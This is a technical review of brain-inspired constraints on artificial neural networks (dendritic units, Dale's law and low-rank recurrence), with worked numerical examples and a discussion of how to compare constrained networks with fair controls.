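# Brain-inspired inductive biases in neural networks: dendritic units, Dale's law and low-rank recurrence

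## Inductive biases and the three features borrowed from the brain

Artificial neural networks take their basic layout from the brain, but their units are far simpler than neurons and their wiring follows few of the brain's rules. Some researchers add a few of the missing features, and three come up repeatedly: units with branching dendrites, units that only excite or only inhibit, and recurrent wiring that acts through a small number of directions. They hope that these networks will cope better with new data, withstand disturbance better, or be easier to understand. Such networks may also give neuroscientists better models of the brain, because they share some of its constraints.

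### Units, weights and recurrence

The standard unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, call such a unit by its usual name, point neuron. It combines all its inputs in a single sum, as though the cell had no spatial extent.

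A layer's weights form a matrix W, and the layer computes r = f(Wx + b), where x holds the inputs, b the constants and r the activities. The entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, so row i lists the connections into unit i and column j lists the connections out of unit j. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets.

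In a recurrent neural network (RNN), the units also receive input from one another. The activity at time t is r_t = f(W_r r_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b), which depends on both the new input and the network's previous state, so the network can retain information after the input that carried it has ended. The same matrix W_r acts at every step. If its largest eigenvalue (roughly, the largest factor by which it rescales a pattern of activity without otherwise changing it) is greater than one in size, activity and training signals can grow exponentially from step to step, and if it is smaller than one, they fade. The size of that eigenvalue is called the spectral radius, and most explanations of why an RNN trains well or badly involve it.

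### Inductive bias

Training data rarely determine which network training produces. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a memory task in which a network receives a number as a brief pulse and has to output the same number after a fixed delay. Its output at any other time does not count. In one solution, the pulse sets the strength of a single self-sustaining pattern of activity, which then barely changes. In another, a chain of patterns carries the number as a signal that grows from one pattern to the next, reaches the output at the right moment and then dies away. Both solve the training task, but if the delay is doubled at test time, the self-sustaining pattern still approximately holds the number, while the chain has lost it. More training examples with the original delay would not distinguish the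 two solutions.

Networks in practical use show the same ambiguity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. They trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The copies scored similarly on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which measure behaviour that the usual score does not cover. If the data alone had been misleading, every copy should have failed in the same way.

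*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that RNNs with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, then measured how much solutions varied across 3,400 RNNs. They stopped training at a common error threshold, doubled the trial length (or the delay, in a task that compares two pulses), and recorded how much the errors varied across networks.

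An inductive bias is anything in a network's design or training that makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning method needs such a bias, because any method that generalises better on some problems does worse on others. The bias may come from the architecture, a penalty added to the loss, pre-training or the optimiser, and it may be unintended. In the memory task, for example, Qian and Pehlevan show that ordinary training from small starting weights produces the self-sustaining pattern rather than the chain. A network without biological constraints therefore still has inductive biases and is not a neutral baseline.

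Convolution is the familiar example of a deliberate inductive bias, and it came from neuroscience. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, trace it to the receptive fields that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the visual system around 1960, where each neuron responds to a small patch of what the eye sees. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and all units of one kind share the same weights. Connecting a 100-by-100 image to a 100-by-100 map of units takes nine weights with a shared 3-by-3 filter, compared with 100 million in a fully connected layer, where every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Because the weights are shared, shifting the image shifts the layer's output in the same way. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) credits this property with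 vastly better generalisation and more efficient use of data.

As Yang and Wang point out, sharing weights in a convolutional network both cuts the number of trainable parameters and builds in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears. A gain over a fully connected network could come from either. Few people worry about this ambiguity for convolution, because the assumption clearly suits images, but it is the main difficulty in interpreting the evidence for constraints copied from neurons and circuits.

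Goyal and Bengio borrow a description of inductive biases as "training data in disguise". A good inductive bias substitutes for examples that the network has not seen, so its advantage may shrink on very large datasets. A constraint that helps a small network on a laboratory task may therefore do little for a model trained on far more data.

### Three facts about brains

Dendrites are the thin branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. In *Drawing inspiration from biological dendrites to empower artificial neural networks*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2021) report that dendrites receive over 90 per cent of the synapses in principal neurons, the main output cells of a brain region. Signals weaken on their way to the cell body, or soma, and weaken further at branch points, so activity on one branch stays partly separate from activity on the others. Many branches also contain channels that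 open once the local voltage is high enough, so two inputs that arrive together on one branch can produce a much larger response than the same two inputs on separate branches. The cell behaves rather like a two-stage network, in which each branch applies its own nonlinearity and the soma combines the results, and a dendritic unit copies this arrangement.

None of this proves that artificial networks need dendrites. Chavlis and Poirazi accept that a network of point neurons can perform the same computations, but argue that performing them inside one cell saves energy and space. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that if a neuron with dendrites is equivalent to a deep network of point neurons, that equivalence gives no reason to think dendrites add anything such networks lack. They also warn that a feature's presence does not prove its function, since evolution leaves by-products and relics.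 They propose that dendrites matter for learning, because separate compartments let a synapse compute an error signal locally. That may well be right about brains, but standard training already delivers an error signal to every weight in an artificial network, so this advantage does not obviously carry over.

The second borrowed feature is Dale's law (also Dale's principle), which modellers implement by giving all of a unit's outgoing connections the same sign, so that each column of the weight matrix is all positive or all negative. The rule is based on the fact that almost every neuron in the cortex releases either glutamate, which typically excites the receiving cell, or GABA, which typically inhibits it. It is a good approximation for the adult cortex but less accurate in other regions and early in development. *Distinct release properties of glutamate/GABA co-transmission serve as a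 frequency-dependent filtering* examines neurons from the supramammillary region, in the hypothalamus, that release both transmitters. Such cells are exceptional in the cortex, but *Paradoxical network excitation by glutamate release from VGluT3+ GABAergic interneurons* describes the prevalence of neurons that release transmitters with differing effects as "rather astonishing", and locates many of them in deeper regions. A transmitter's effect also depends on the receiving cell, and *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that GABA can excite early in development.

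Low-rank recurrence, unlike the other two features, is motivated by recordings of population activity. The joint activity of a hundred simultaneously recorded neurons at any moment is a point in a hundred-dimensional space. During a task, that point often stays close to a surface with only a few dimensions, so a handful of latent variables summarise most of the activity. Modellers build this in by giving the recurrent weight matrix a low rank, so it can act through only a few independent directions.

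Anatomists can see dendrites and test which transmitter a neuron releases, but low rank is an assumption about wiring that modellers draw from activity. The inference is weak because high-rank wiring can also keep recurrent activity low-dimensional. When Qian and Pehlevan optimised networks to solve the memory task with as little activity as possible, the solutions were chain-like and the rank of the weights rose, yet the effective dimension of the activity stayed small because the most amplified pattern was much larger than the rest. (The dimension did grow when they added a penalty for sensitivity to noise.) The small patterns still had a strong causal effect on the output. Something similar may happen in the brain, since the paper cites work on a premotor area in which directions that account for little of the variance have a disproportionately large influence on behaviour.

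### What "better" can mean

A claim that a constrained network is better may mean that it is more accurate on new data of the same kind, as measured on a random held-out portion of the dataset. It may mean that the network is more robust to noise in its inputs or units, or to distribution shift, such as longer delays or pictures from a different camera. It may mean that training is more stable, in that the loss falls more smoothly and a wider range of learning rates (step sizes) works. Or it may mean that people can interpret the network more easily.

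An improvement in one of these outcomes does not imply an improvement in the others. The copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained had equal held-out accuracy but performed differently on stress tests. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, networks that changed their internal features more during training developed more similar dynamics, but their errors on longer trials varied more. Differences in training stability are particularly easy to mistake for something else. If the ordinary network never trained properly at the chosen learning rate, the constrained one will beat it on almost any test because of a difference in optimisation.

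Interpretability needs dividing again, because researchers use the word for at least four properties:

- Single units may be readable, each responding to one class or variable. The opposite is mixed selectivity, which is common in the prefrontal cortex.
- The wiring may be modular, with groups of units that connect in one way among themselves and in another way to outsiders. An analyst can sort units by the choice they favour and check whether the weights form blocks.
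- The dynamics may have a short description. Analysts look for fixed points, states at which the activity stops changing. A row of them, known as a line attractor, can store a quantity such as the frequency of a vibration.
- The account of the network may correctly predict what an intervention will do, for example when someone silences a group of units or cuts the connections between two groups.

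The last property is the most demanding, and the others do not guarantee it. An analyst who summarised the chain-like memory network by its largest pattern of activity would misjudge which disturbances matter. A readable network may also be the wrong model of a brain. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, penalised new RNNs for resembling ones they had already trained. The new networks solved the same tasks using constantly changing activity instead of the usual fixed points, and some did better outside the training conditions. Recordings from animals holding something in memory often show changing activity too.

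### Matched controls and the main positions

Each constraint also changes other properties of the network, and any of these changes might be the real source of a gain. Splitting inputs among branches usually leaves fewer connections, which Chavlis and Poirazi liken to dropout, a standard technique that silences random parts of a network during training. Fixing the signs of the weights alters their starting values and therefore the spectral radius. Low rank reduces the number of parameters. A full recurrent matrix for 1,000 units has a million entries, while a rank-two version needs 4,000.

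A matched control is a comparison network that shares the changes that come with a biological constraint but lacks the constraint itself. Wang and colleagues give a good example. They gave an ordinary RNN the same kind of starting weights as their Dale's-law network, and in another test rescaled every model to the same initial spectral radius. They also built a network in which each weight, instead of each unit, has its own sign, which separates the effect of Dale's law from the effect of storing a weight's sign and size separately. For dendritic units, the obvious control is a network with the same number of trainable weights. Tuning also needs to be matched, because a learning rate that suits one design can severely impair another. A convincing case needs several controls because no single one matches every property. For example, networks with equal numbers of weights often have unequal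 numbers of units.

Researchers differ on what to expect from these constraints. Wang and colleagues regard Dale's law as a useful prior that steers training towards stable and modular solutions. Chavlis and Poirazi have similar hopes for dendrites, mainly because of their efficiency.

Others see Dale's law mainly as a drawback, because forcing one sign on all of a unit's outgoing weights rules out many networks of the same size, and early attempts often trained slowly or performed worse. On this view, the constraint is justified when the goal is to model brains. A unit that both excites and inhibits has no clear counterpart among recorded cells, and studying what inhibitory neurons contribute to a circuit requires a network with inhibitory units.

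A more deflationary view is that the gains are real but come from generic regularisation, meaning techniques that limit a network's complexity so that it generalises better. The results of Huang and colleagues give this view some support. Penalising rank and penalising the number of active connections each made independently trained RNNs more alike, and neither penalty needs a biological justification. Wang and colleagues also partly concede the point, saying that their own method acts as a regulariser and helps most where training is unstable. A regulariser taken from the brain could still be an unusually good one, but defenders of the biology need to show that it beats a non-biological restriction of similar strength.

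## How each constraint is written into a network

All three constraints act on the weights, and the constrained networks still train by gradient descent. Each constraint can be implemented in several ways, which differ in how many parameters the network stores, their starting values and which of them training can change. The right matched control depends on these details.

### Dendrites as two sparse layers

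Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, build each dendritic unit from point neurons, with one for each dendrite and another for the soma, which takes the dendrites' outputs as its inputs. They call the weights from inputs to dendrites synaptic weights and those from dendrites to somas cable weights. A complete network has a layer of dendrites, a layer of somas and a fully connected output layer.

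For example, a unit might have four inputs and two dendrites, with inputs 1 and 2 reaching the first dendrite and inputs 3 and 4 the second. Every weight is 1, and each dendrite adds a constant of −1. The nonlinearity, as in the paper, leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. If inputs 1 and 2 are active, the first dendrite outputs 2 − 1 = 1 and the second outputs −0.1, so the soma receives 0.9. If inputs 1 and 3 are active instead, each dendrite's sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so the soma receives 0. A point neuron with equal weights on the four inputs would respond the same way in both cases.

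Removing most of the connections from an ordinary two-layer network, in the right pattern, makes it a dendritic one. Chavlis and Poirazi specify the pattern with a mask M, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight matrix W. Before training, they set W ← W ⊙ M, where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In the example, the mask for the synaptic weights has rows [1, 1, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1]. The mask for the cable weights has a single 1 in each column, because each dendrite belongs to one soma.

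Chavlis and Poirazi multiply both the starting weights and the gradients by the same mask, which keeps the missing connections at zero throughout training. If they masked only the starting weights, the first training step would restore the missing connections, because the gradient for a connection depends on the activity at one end and the error at the other, so it is usually nonzero even where the weight is zero.

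The masks remove many weights. For example, a network might have 256 somas with eight dendrites each, and each dendrite might receive 16 inputs from a 784-pixel image. The 2,048 dendrites then have 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 synaptic weights and 2,048 cable weights, or 34,816 in total. Dense layers with the same numbers of units need 784 × 2,048 = 1,605,632 weights and 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 weights, about 61 times as many in total. Three quarters of the reduction comes from limiting each dendrite to 16 pixels, and the rest comes from connecting each dendrite to only one soma.

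Chavlis and Poirazi try four ways of choosing the pixels:

- Random sampling gives each dendrite 16 pixels from anywhere in the image.
- Local sampling picks a random centre for each dendrite and gives it the surrounding 4-by-4 patch. Dendrites of the same soma may look at distant parts of the image.
- Global sampling picks a centre for each soma and places the patches of all its dendrites around that point.
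- Full sampling gives every dendrite every pixel, and keeps only the tree-like wiring between dendrites and somas.

Like a convolutional layer, the local and global schemes build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, but they do not share weights between patches. Full sampling isolates the effect of the wiring, but it would increase the example network to 1,607,680 weights.

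When Chavlis and Poirazi compare architectures, they give the dense network as many units in each hidden layer as the dendritic network, which means it has far more weights. Matching the number of weights instead would make the unit counts differ, since a single dense layer with 34,816 weights could have only 44 units on a 784-pixel image. A third control matches the number of both units and weights but places the connections at random. It is probably the most informative of the three, because such a dendritic network is, in machine-learning terms, a sparse network with an unusual pattern of connections.

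The masking does not save computing time either. With standard software, it is an extra operation at every step, and Chavlis and Poirazi acknowledge that it adds computation to training. They also let the cable weights take either sign, so a strongly active dendrite can suppress its own soma. They suggest that positive cable weights would be more realistic.

Some dendritic constraints do not add branches to a unit. In *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021) divide the weights of a unit's incoming connections by the number of those connections. The rule comes from the biophysics of dendrites, but the unit remains a point neuron.

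### Branches that subtract or divide

In Chavlis and Poirazi's design, a branch adds up its inputs as a point neuron does. Real synapses change how easily current crosses the membrane, so the effect of one input depends on the others. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (Safaai, Richards and colleagues, 2026) presents DendriNet, a framework that can use either kind of integration.

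A DendriNet unit is a tree of compartments, each representing one stretch of dendrite. The notation [2,2] describes a soma with two branches that each split into two more, which makes 2 + 4 = 6 compartments. A [3,3,3,3] tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. Each compartment receives a total excitatory input E, a total inhibitory input I, and C, the weighted sum of its child branches' outputs. G is the sum of the weights on those outputs. All these weights are non-negative.

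Under shunting inhibition, the compartment computes

u = (E + C) / (1 + E + I + G).

Under the additive rule, it computes

u = E − I + C.

The shunting formula comes from a simplified electrical balance. Excitation pulls the voltage u towards 1 with strength E, while inhibition and a constant leak pull it towards 0 with strengths I and 1. The child branches supply C and drain Gu. The voltage settles where E(1 − u) − Iu − u + C − Gu = 0, and solving for u gives the formula.

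A terminal branch has no children, so C and G are zero. With E = 2 and I = 1, the shunting rule gives 2/4 = 0.50 and the additive rule gives 1. Making the image twice as bright doubles both inputs, which raises the shunting result only to 4/7 ≈ 0.57 but doubles the additive result to 2. The shunting result stays below 2/3, the ratio of E to E + I, however bright the image becomes.

The two rules differ in more than their treatment of inhibition. Excitation also appears in the denominator of the shunting rule, so it has diminishing returns even when I = 0. Silent child branches lower the shunting result too. Suppose the branch with E = 2 and I = 1 has two children, each with a coupling weight of 1. If neither child is active, C is 0 but G is still 2, so the shunting result drops from 0.50 to 2/6 ≈ 0.33, while the additive result stays at 1. Safaai and colleagues therefore describe their comparison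 as between complete integration rules, and a difference in performance does not by itself show what inhibition contributes.

After either rule, the compartment outputs a = [1 + tanh(m(u − b))]/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Training sets the slope m and the midpoint b separately for each compartment. A steep slope can undo much of the compression. With m = 20 and b = 0.5, the rise in u from 0.50 to 0.57 increases the output from 0.50 to about 0.95. A trained network may therefore still respond to changes in brightness, even with the shunting formula.

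Safaai and colleagues choose the connections in two ways. In some networks, they pick each compartment's inputs in advance and train only the weights. In others, the network stores a weight for every possible input, but each compartment uses only its strongest weights at each step. Only the weights in use receive gradients, but they also shrink slightly, so unused weights can overtake them and the wiring can change until training ends.

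A network of 64 units with [3,3,3,3] trees, and 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory contacts per compartment, has 384,000 contacts whether its wiring is chosen in advance or learned. It trains 409,946 parameters with wiring chosen in advance and 47,211,866 with learned wiring, about 115 times as many. The unused weights can be discarded after training, so a network with learned wiring may be small in use but not during training. A control matched to its size at one stage can therefore be badly mismatched at the other.

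DendriNet also allows a cleaner test of depth. Trees of the forms [120], [10,11], [8,2,6] and [3,3,3,3] have from one to four successive stages, but all have 120 compartments. If the wiring is chosen in advance, they can also have the same number of contacts and parameters.

The simplest DendriNet models use non-negative weights and separate excitatory and inhibitory inputs, which resembles Dale's law, but their inhibition does not come from inhibitory units. The same image supplies both inputs, so one pixel can excite and inhibit the same compartment. Safaai and colleagues treat the two pathways as representing two groups of cells with identical tuning. Their larger networks include inhibitory units, which act within a layer, and only the excitatory units send output to the next layer.

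### Giving each unit one sign

The standard way to impose Dale's law is to write the recurrent matrix as W = QD. Q is a matrix of non-negative connection strengths, and D is a diagonal matrix with +1 for each excitatory unit and −1 for each inhibitory one. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, used this form to train RNNs on tasks from animal experiments. For two excitatory units and one inhibitory unit, a possible choice is

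Q = [[0, 0.4, 0.5], [0.3, 0, 0.2], [0.6, 0.1, 0]] and D = diag(1, 1, −1),

which gives

W = [[0, 0.4, −0.5], [0.3, 0, −0.2], [0.6, 0.1, 0]].

The third column, which holds the third unit's outgoing connections, is now negative. D has to be on the right because on the left it would set the sign of each row, which holds the connections a unit receives.

The activities must also be non-negative, because an excitatory unit with negative activity would inhibit its targets through its positive weights. Song and colleagues therefore set negative activities to zero. They also make the input weights non-negative and usually let only excitatory units drive the output, since long-range connections in the mammalian cortex are excitatory. Masks like those in the dendritic networks remove self-connections or impose a known wiring diagram, and a separate matrix can fix individual weights at preset values.

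Gradient descent can change a synapse from excitatory to inhibitory (Cornford, 2025), so weights that start with the right signs may not keep them. *Interneurons accelerate learning dynamics in recurrent neural networks for statistical adaptation* (2022) points out that a network that represents inhibition with a minus sign can still violate Dale's law if the matrix after the sign has negative entries. The paper enforces the law by clipping, W ← [W + ηΔ]₊, where ηΔ is the training step and the brackets replace negative entries with zero.

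The alternatives to clipping store an unrestricted number θ for each connection and compute a non-negative strength from it. The table shows how a connection of strength 0.03 changes when a step lowers the stored number by 0.05.

| Method | Strength | Strength after the step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | the stored number, with negative values reset to 0 | 0 | A later step can raise it again |
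| ReLU | θ if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | It receives no gradient while θ is negative, so it tends to stay at 0 |
| Absolute value | the size of θ | 0.02 | It can keep changing |
| Exponential | e^θ | about 0.029 | It can approach 0 but never reach it |

Song and colleagues keep their weights non-negative with a rectified linear unit (ReLU) and mention the absolute value as an alternative. DendriNet uses softplus, log(1 + e^θ), which is close to the exponential e^θ when the strength is small. The choice affects how sparse the trained network becomes, because clipping and ReLU produce exact zeros and the other methods generally do not.

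*Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* (2022) uses the exponential in a network copied from the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, and multiplies each strength by a sign taken from the wiring diagram. It trains the network with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks, instead of gradient descent. Each connection has its own sign, so the formula keeps a synapse from changing sign but would not by itself prevent one unit from having outgoing connections of both signs. This condition is weaker than Dale's law as neuroscientists usually state it.

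In *Learning better with Dale's Law* (2023), Li, Cornford and colleagues call the standard design a column excitation-inhibition network, or ColEI. They draw its initial weight magnitudes from exponential distributions, with means chosen so that each unit's excitatory and inhibitory inputs cancel. With four excitatory units for every inhibitory one, inhibitory weights must on average be four times as strong. They then rescale the recurrent matrix to a spectral radius of 1.5 and clip the weights after every training step. DBPN, a more recent design that Wang and colleagues use as a baseline, also clips the weights but draws their initial magnitudes from a uniform distribution. In both designs, the modeller decides before training which units excite and which inhibit.

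### Inhibition through separate units

A unit in a ColEI network cannot excite one neighbour and inhibit another. In the cortex, an excitatory cell can do something close to this by exciting an inhibitory cell, which then inhibits the second neighbour. Cornford, Kalajdzievski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to live with Dale's principle*, built this detour into feedforward networks that they call Dale's ANNs (DANNs), and Li and colleagues extended the design to recurrent ones. A DANN replaces each ordinary weight matrix with

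W = W_EE − W_EI W_IE,

where all three matrices on the right are non-negative. W_EE holds the connections between excitatory units, W_IE those from excitatory to inhibitory units, and W_EI those from inhibitory units back to excitatory ones.

Take two excitatory units and one inhibitory unit, with

W_EE = [[0.5, 0.1], [0.2, 0.6]], W_IE = [0.35, 0.35] and W_EI = [1, 1]ᵀ,

where ᵀ turns the row into a column. The product W_EI W_IE is a 2-by-2 matrix with 0.35 in every position, so

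W = [[0.15, −0.25], [−0.15, 0.25]].

Both columns contain both signs, which seems to break Dale's law. But the entries of W are net effects, and no single connection corresponds to them. If the first excitatory unit has an activity of 1 and the second is silent, the first sends 0.5 to itself and 0.2 to the second. It also raises the inhibitory unit's activity to 0.35, and that unit then subtracts 0.35 from both. The net effect on the second unit is 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15. Writing out the connections among all three units, with the inhibitory unit last, gives

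[[0.5, 0.1, −1], [0.2, 0.6, −1], [0.35, 0.35, 0]],

and here every column has a single sign.

This calculation assumes that the inhibitory unit responds linearly and within the same time step. Assuming linearity doesn't change the result, because the unit's input is never negative and a ReLU would leave it unchanged. Omitting the delay is a simplification, but the fast inhibitory circuits that inspired the design partly justify it.

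A DANN with as many inhibitory units as excitatory ones can reproduce any weight matrix, because W_EE can hold the positive entries while each inhibitory unit carries the negative effects of one excitatory unit. With fewer inhibitory units, the rank of the subtracted part cannot exceed their number. A DANN therefore avoids most of the limits that Dale's law puts on an ordinary column-signed network, so it is useful to modellers but a weak test of whether those limits help. It also has more weights than an unconstrained network: with 100 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units, its three matrices contain 10,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 12,000 entries, compared with 10,000 for an unconstrained network of 100 units.

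The starting values in the example follow the recipe of Li and colleagues. Each row of W_IE is the average of the rows of W_EE, and each row of W_EI sums to 1. Inhibition then subtracts the average recurrent input from every unit, and the columns of W sum to zero. Cornford and colleagues relate DANNs to normalisation, a set of standard techniques that keep the mean and spread of a layer's activity steady. They also rescale the updates to the inhibitory units' parameters using the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in a parameter alters the network's output. When a DANN trains well, its starting values and rescaled updates are therefore part of the reason, along with its separate inhibitory units.

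### Signs that training can change

Wang and colleagues return to W = QD but let training decide which units excite. Their network, called EISep, gives each unit two scores, one for being excitatory and one for being inhibitory. Simply choosing the higher score would give training nothing to work with, because a small change in a score usually leaves the choice, and so the loss, exactly as it was. EISep uses a smooth substitute called Gumbel-Softmax. At each sampling it adds random noise to both scores and computes

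e = tanh(d / 2τ),

where d is the excitatory score minus the inhibitory one, noise included, and τ is a temperature, here 0.1. The value e takes the place of +1 or −1 in D.

If a unit's excitatory score exceeds its inhibitory score by 0.3 and the noise cancels, e = tanh(1.5) ≈ 0.91 and the unit is excitatory. If the noise instead favours inhibition by 0.5, d = −0.2 and e ≈ −0.76. The unit is excitatory about 57 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.3, and over 99 per cent of the time with a gap of 5. At test time there is no noise, and the higher score sets the sign to exactly +1 or −1.

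The weights would not settle if units switched identity often, so Wang and colleagues penalise the entropy of each unit's scores, which is highest when the two scores are equal. Widening the gap between the scores from 0.3 to 5 lowers the entropy from 0.68 to 0.04. The penalty therefore pushes each unit towards a definite identity without favouring either one.

A unit still obeys Dale's law when e has an intermediate value, because e multiplies the unit's whole column. All its outgoing recurrent weights have the same sign at every step, and a value of 0.91 only makes them a little weaker. The unit may still change from excitatory to inhibitory during training, which Wang and colleagues compare loosely to early development, without suggesting that such switches are common in the brain. The constraint covers only the recurrent weights. The input and output weights start as orthogonal matrices,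 which generally contain both signs, so a unit can drive one output up and another down.

The connection strengths are Q = ReLU(W₀), where the entries of W₀ start as random numbers from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so about half the strengths start at exactly zero. Wang and colleagues chose this rectified Gaussian start because it gives a smaller spectral radius than the exponential one. ReLU passes no gradient to negative entries of W₀, and training uses no other penalty that would move them, so the connections that start at zero stay there. In effect, EISep deletes about half its recurrent connections at random before training. Some of its sparsity therefore comes from the parameterisation and would appear even if Dale's law did not produce sparsity. Wang and colleagues' comparisons include a variant that uses absolute values instead of ReLU and keeps every connection.

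The signs themselves cost little. For 64 units, the scores add 128 parameters to a recurrent matrix of 4,096.

All these designs restrict the connections that carry activity forward, but not the signals that train them. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) notes that most rely on backpropagation (the standard method for computing gradients) or a similar method, and that a biological implementation of this training would violate Dale's law. This is a serious gap in a theory of how brains learn, but it does not affect how well the trained network generalises.

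### Limiting the rank

A low-rank RNN stores two thin matrices in place of one square one, and computes its recurrent weights as

J = MNᵀ.

For n units and rank R, M and N each have n rows and R columns. (This M is unrelated to the masks above.) In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) use this form in a model of brain recordings, where a second network generates M and N for each trial. They chose low rank to reduce the number of candidate matrices, because a great many full matrices can reproduce the same recorded activity.

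With three units and rank one, let M be the column (1, 2, −1) and N the column (0.5, 0, 1). Then

J = [[0.5, 0, 1], [1, 0, 2], [−0.5, 0, −1]].

If the units' activities are (2, 1, 1), the network uses N to combine them into one number, 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, then multiplies M by that number and sends the result, (2, 4, −2), back to the units. Any other activity would produce a multiple of the same pattern. With rank two there are two such numbers and two patterns. Mathematicians can use this low-rank structure to reduce the dynamics to a few variables.

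The two thin matrices contain 2nR numbers, so a network of 1,000 units at rank two has 4,000 recurrent weights. Slightly fewer are free, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, doubling M and halving N leaves the product unchanged. Individual columns of M and N therefore have no fixed meaning unless the modeller adds another rule. An ordinary RNN with the same number of recurrent weights would have only 63 units, so it would be a poor match in other ways.

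Sparsity reduces the number of free parameters by removing most of the connections, though the weight matrix may still have full rank. Low rank reduces it by making the connection strengths depend on one another, and the network can still connect every unit to every other.

Low rank and Dale's law also constrain each other. In the example, the first unit violates the law because it excites two units and inhibits the third. At rank one, every column of J is a multiple of the single column of M, so the network obeys the law only if the entries of M all have the same sign. Higher ranks are less restrictive, but factors trained without sign constraints will usually violate the law.

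Researchers speak of low-rank networks in three situations. In the simplest, they fix the rank before training by storing only M and N, so the matrix can never exceed that rank. Jamkhandi and colleagues refer to a "low-rank penalty", but their equation fixes the rank in this way. In one test they set it to five to match the network that generated the data. Starting an ordinary square matrix at low rank would not have the same effect, because training can raise its rank.

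A true penalty leaves the square matrix in place and adds a term to the loss. Rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so the usual substitute is the sum of the singular values. The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has singular values of 3, for the pattern in which both units are active together, and 1, for the pattern in which one rises as the other falls. The penalty pushes both values down at the same rate, so the smaller one reaches zero first unless the task depends on it. The network can keep any pattern that reduces its errors by more than it adds to the penalty. Huang and colleagues used this softer constraint in their experiments that penalised rank, and their networks still had a full matrix of trainable weights.

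Truncation comes after training. The analyst splits the trained matrix into its singular values and the patterns that go with them, keeps the largest few values, and sets the rest to zero. This is not an inductive bias, because it doesn't affect which solution training finds. It tests how many directions the trained network needs, but a direction with a small singular value can still matter to the task. For example, truncating [[2, 1], [1, 2]] to rank one gives [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]], the closest rank-one matrix. The original matrix maps the activity (1, −1) to (1, −1), while the truncated one maps it to (0, 0). If the task depends on which of the two units is more active, truncation removes the information the network needs, even though it drops only the smaller singular value.

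## What mathematics shows about constrained networks

Most of these constraints only restrict the weights a network can have. The exceptions are designs that add something, such as branches that perform division or the extra inhibitory units in a DANN. An unconstrained network of the same size can have the same weights as any masked dendritic, column-signed or rank-two network, so its lowest possible training loss is at least as low. To help, such a restriction has to make good solutions easier to find, steer training towards solutions that generalise, or make the result easier to analyse. The strongest mathematical results are about ease of analysis, mainly for low-rank networks.

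### How one number can describe a whole network

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, work in continuous time. Each unit i has a total input x_i, which leaks away unless other units sustain it:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j).

The function tanh turns a unit's total input into an activity between −1 and 1, and time is measured in units of the leak's time constant. In the simplest low-rank case, J = mnᵀ/N, where N is now the number of units and m and n are column vectors with one entry per unit.

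With this J, the recurrent input to unit i is m_i multiplied by (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(x_j). As in the earlier rank-one example, the wiring can only send back multiples of one pattern, here m. Any part of x that is perpendicular to m gets no recurrent support, and the leak shrinks it to under 1 per cent of its size within five time constants. What remains has the form x_i = κm_i, with a single number κ for the whole network. Putting this into the first equation gives

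dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(m_j κ).

The N equations are now reduced to one, and κ is the network's latent variable. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* that the reduction holds for a low-rank network of any finite size and for any values of m and n. *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* notes that if the network starts off the line through m, the analyst can treat the starting state as an additional input.

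Suppose every m_i is 1 and every n_i is 2. The equation becomes

dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ,

and κ stops changing at 0 and at about ±1.92. Near 0, tanh κ is almost equal to κ, so the right-hand side is about +κ and any small deviation grows. At κ = 1.5 the right-hand side is about 0.31 and at κ = 2.5 it is about −0.53, so κ approaches 1.92 from both sides. The same happens around −1.92. The network is therefore a one-bit memory. A brief positive input sends it to one stable state, a brief negative input sends it to the other, and it stays there until something pushes κ across 0.

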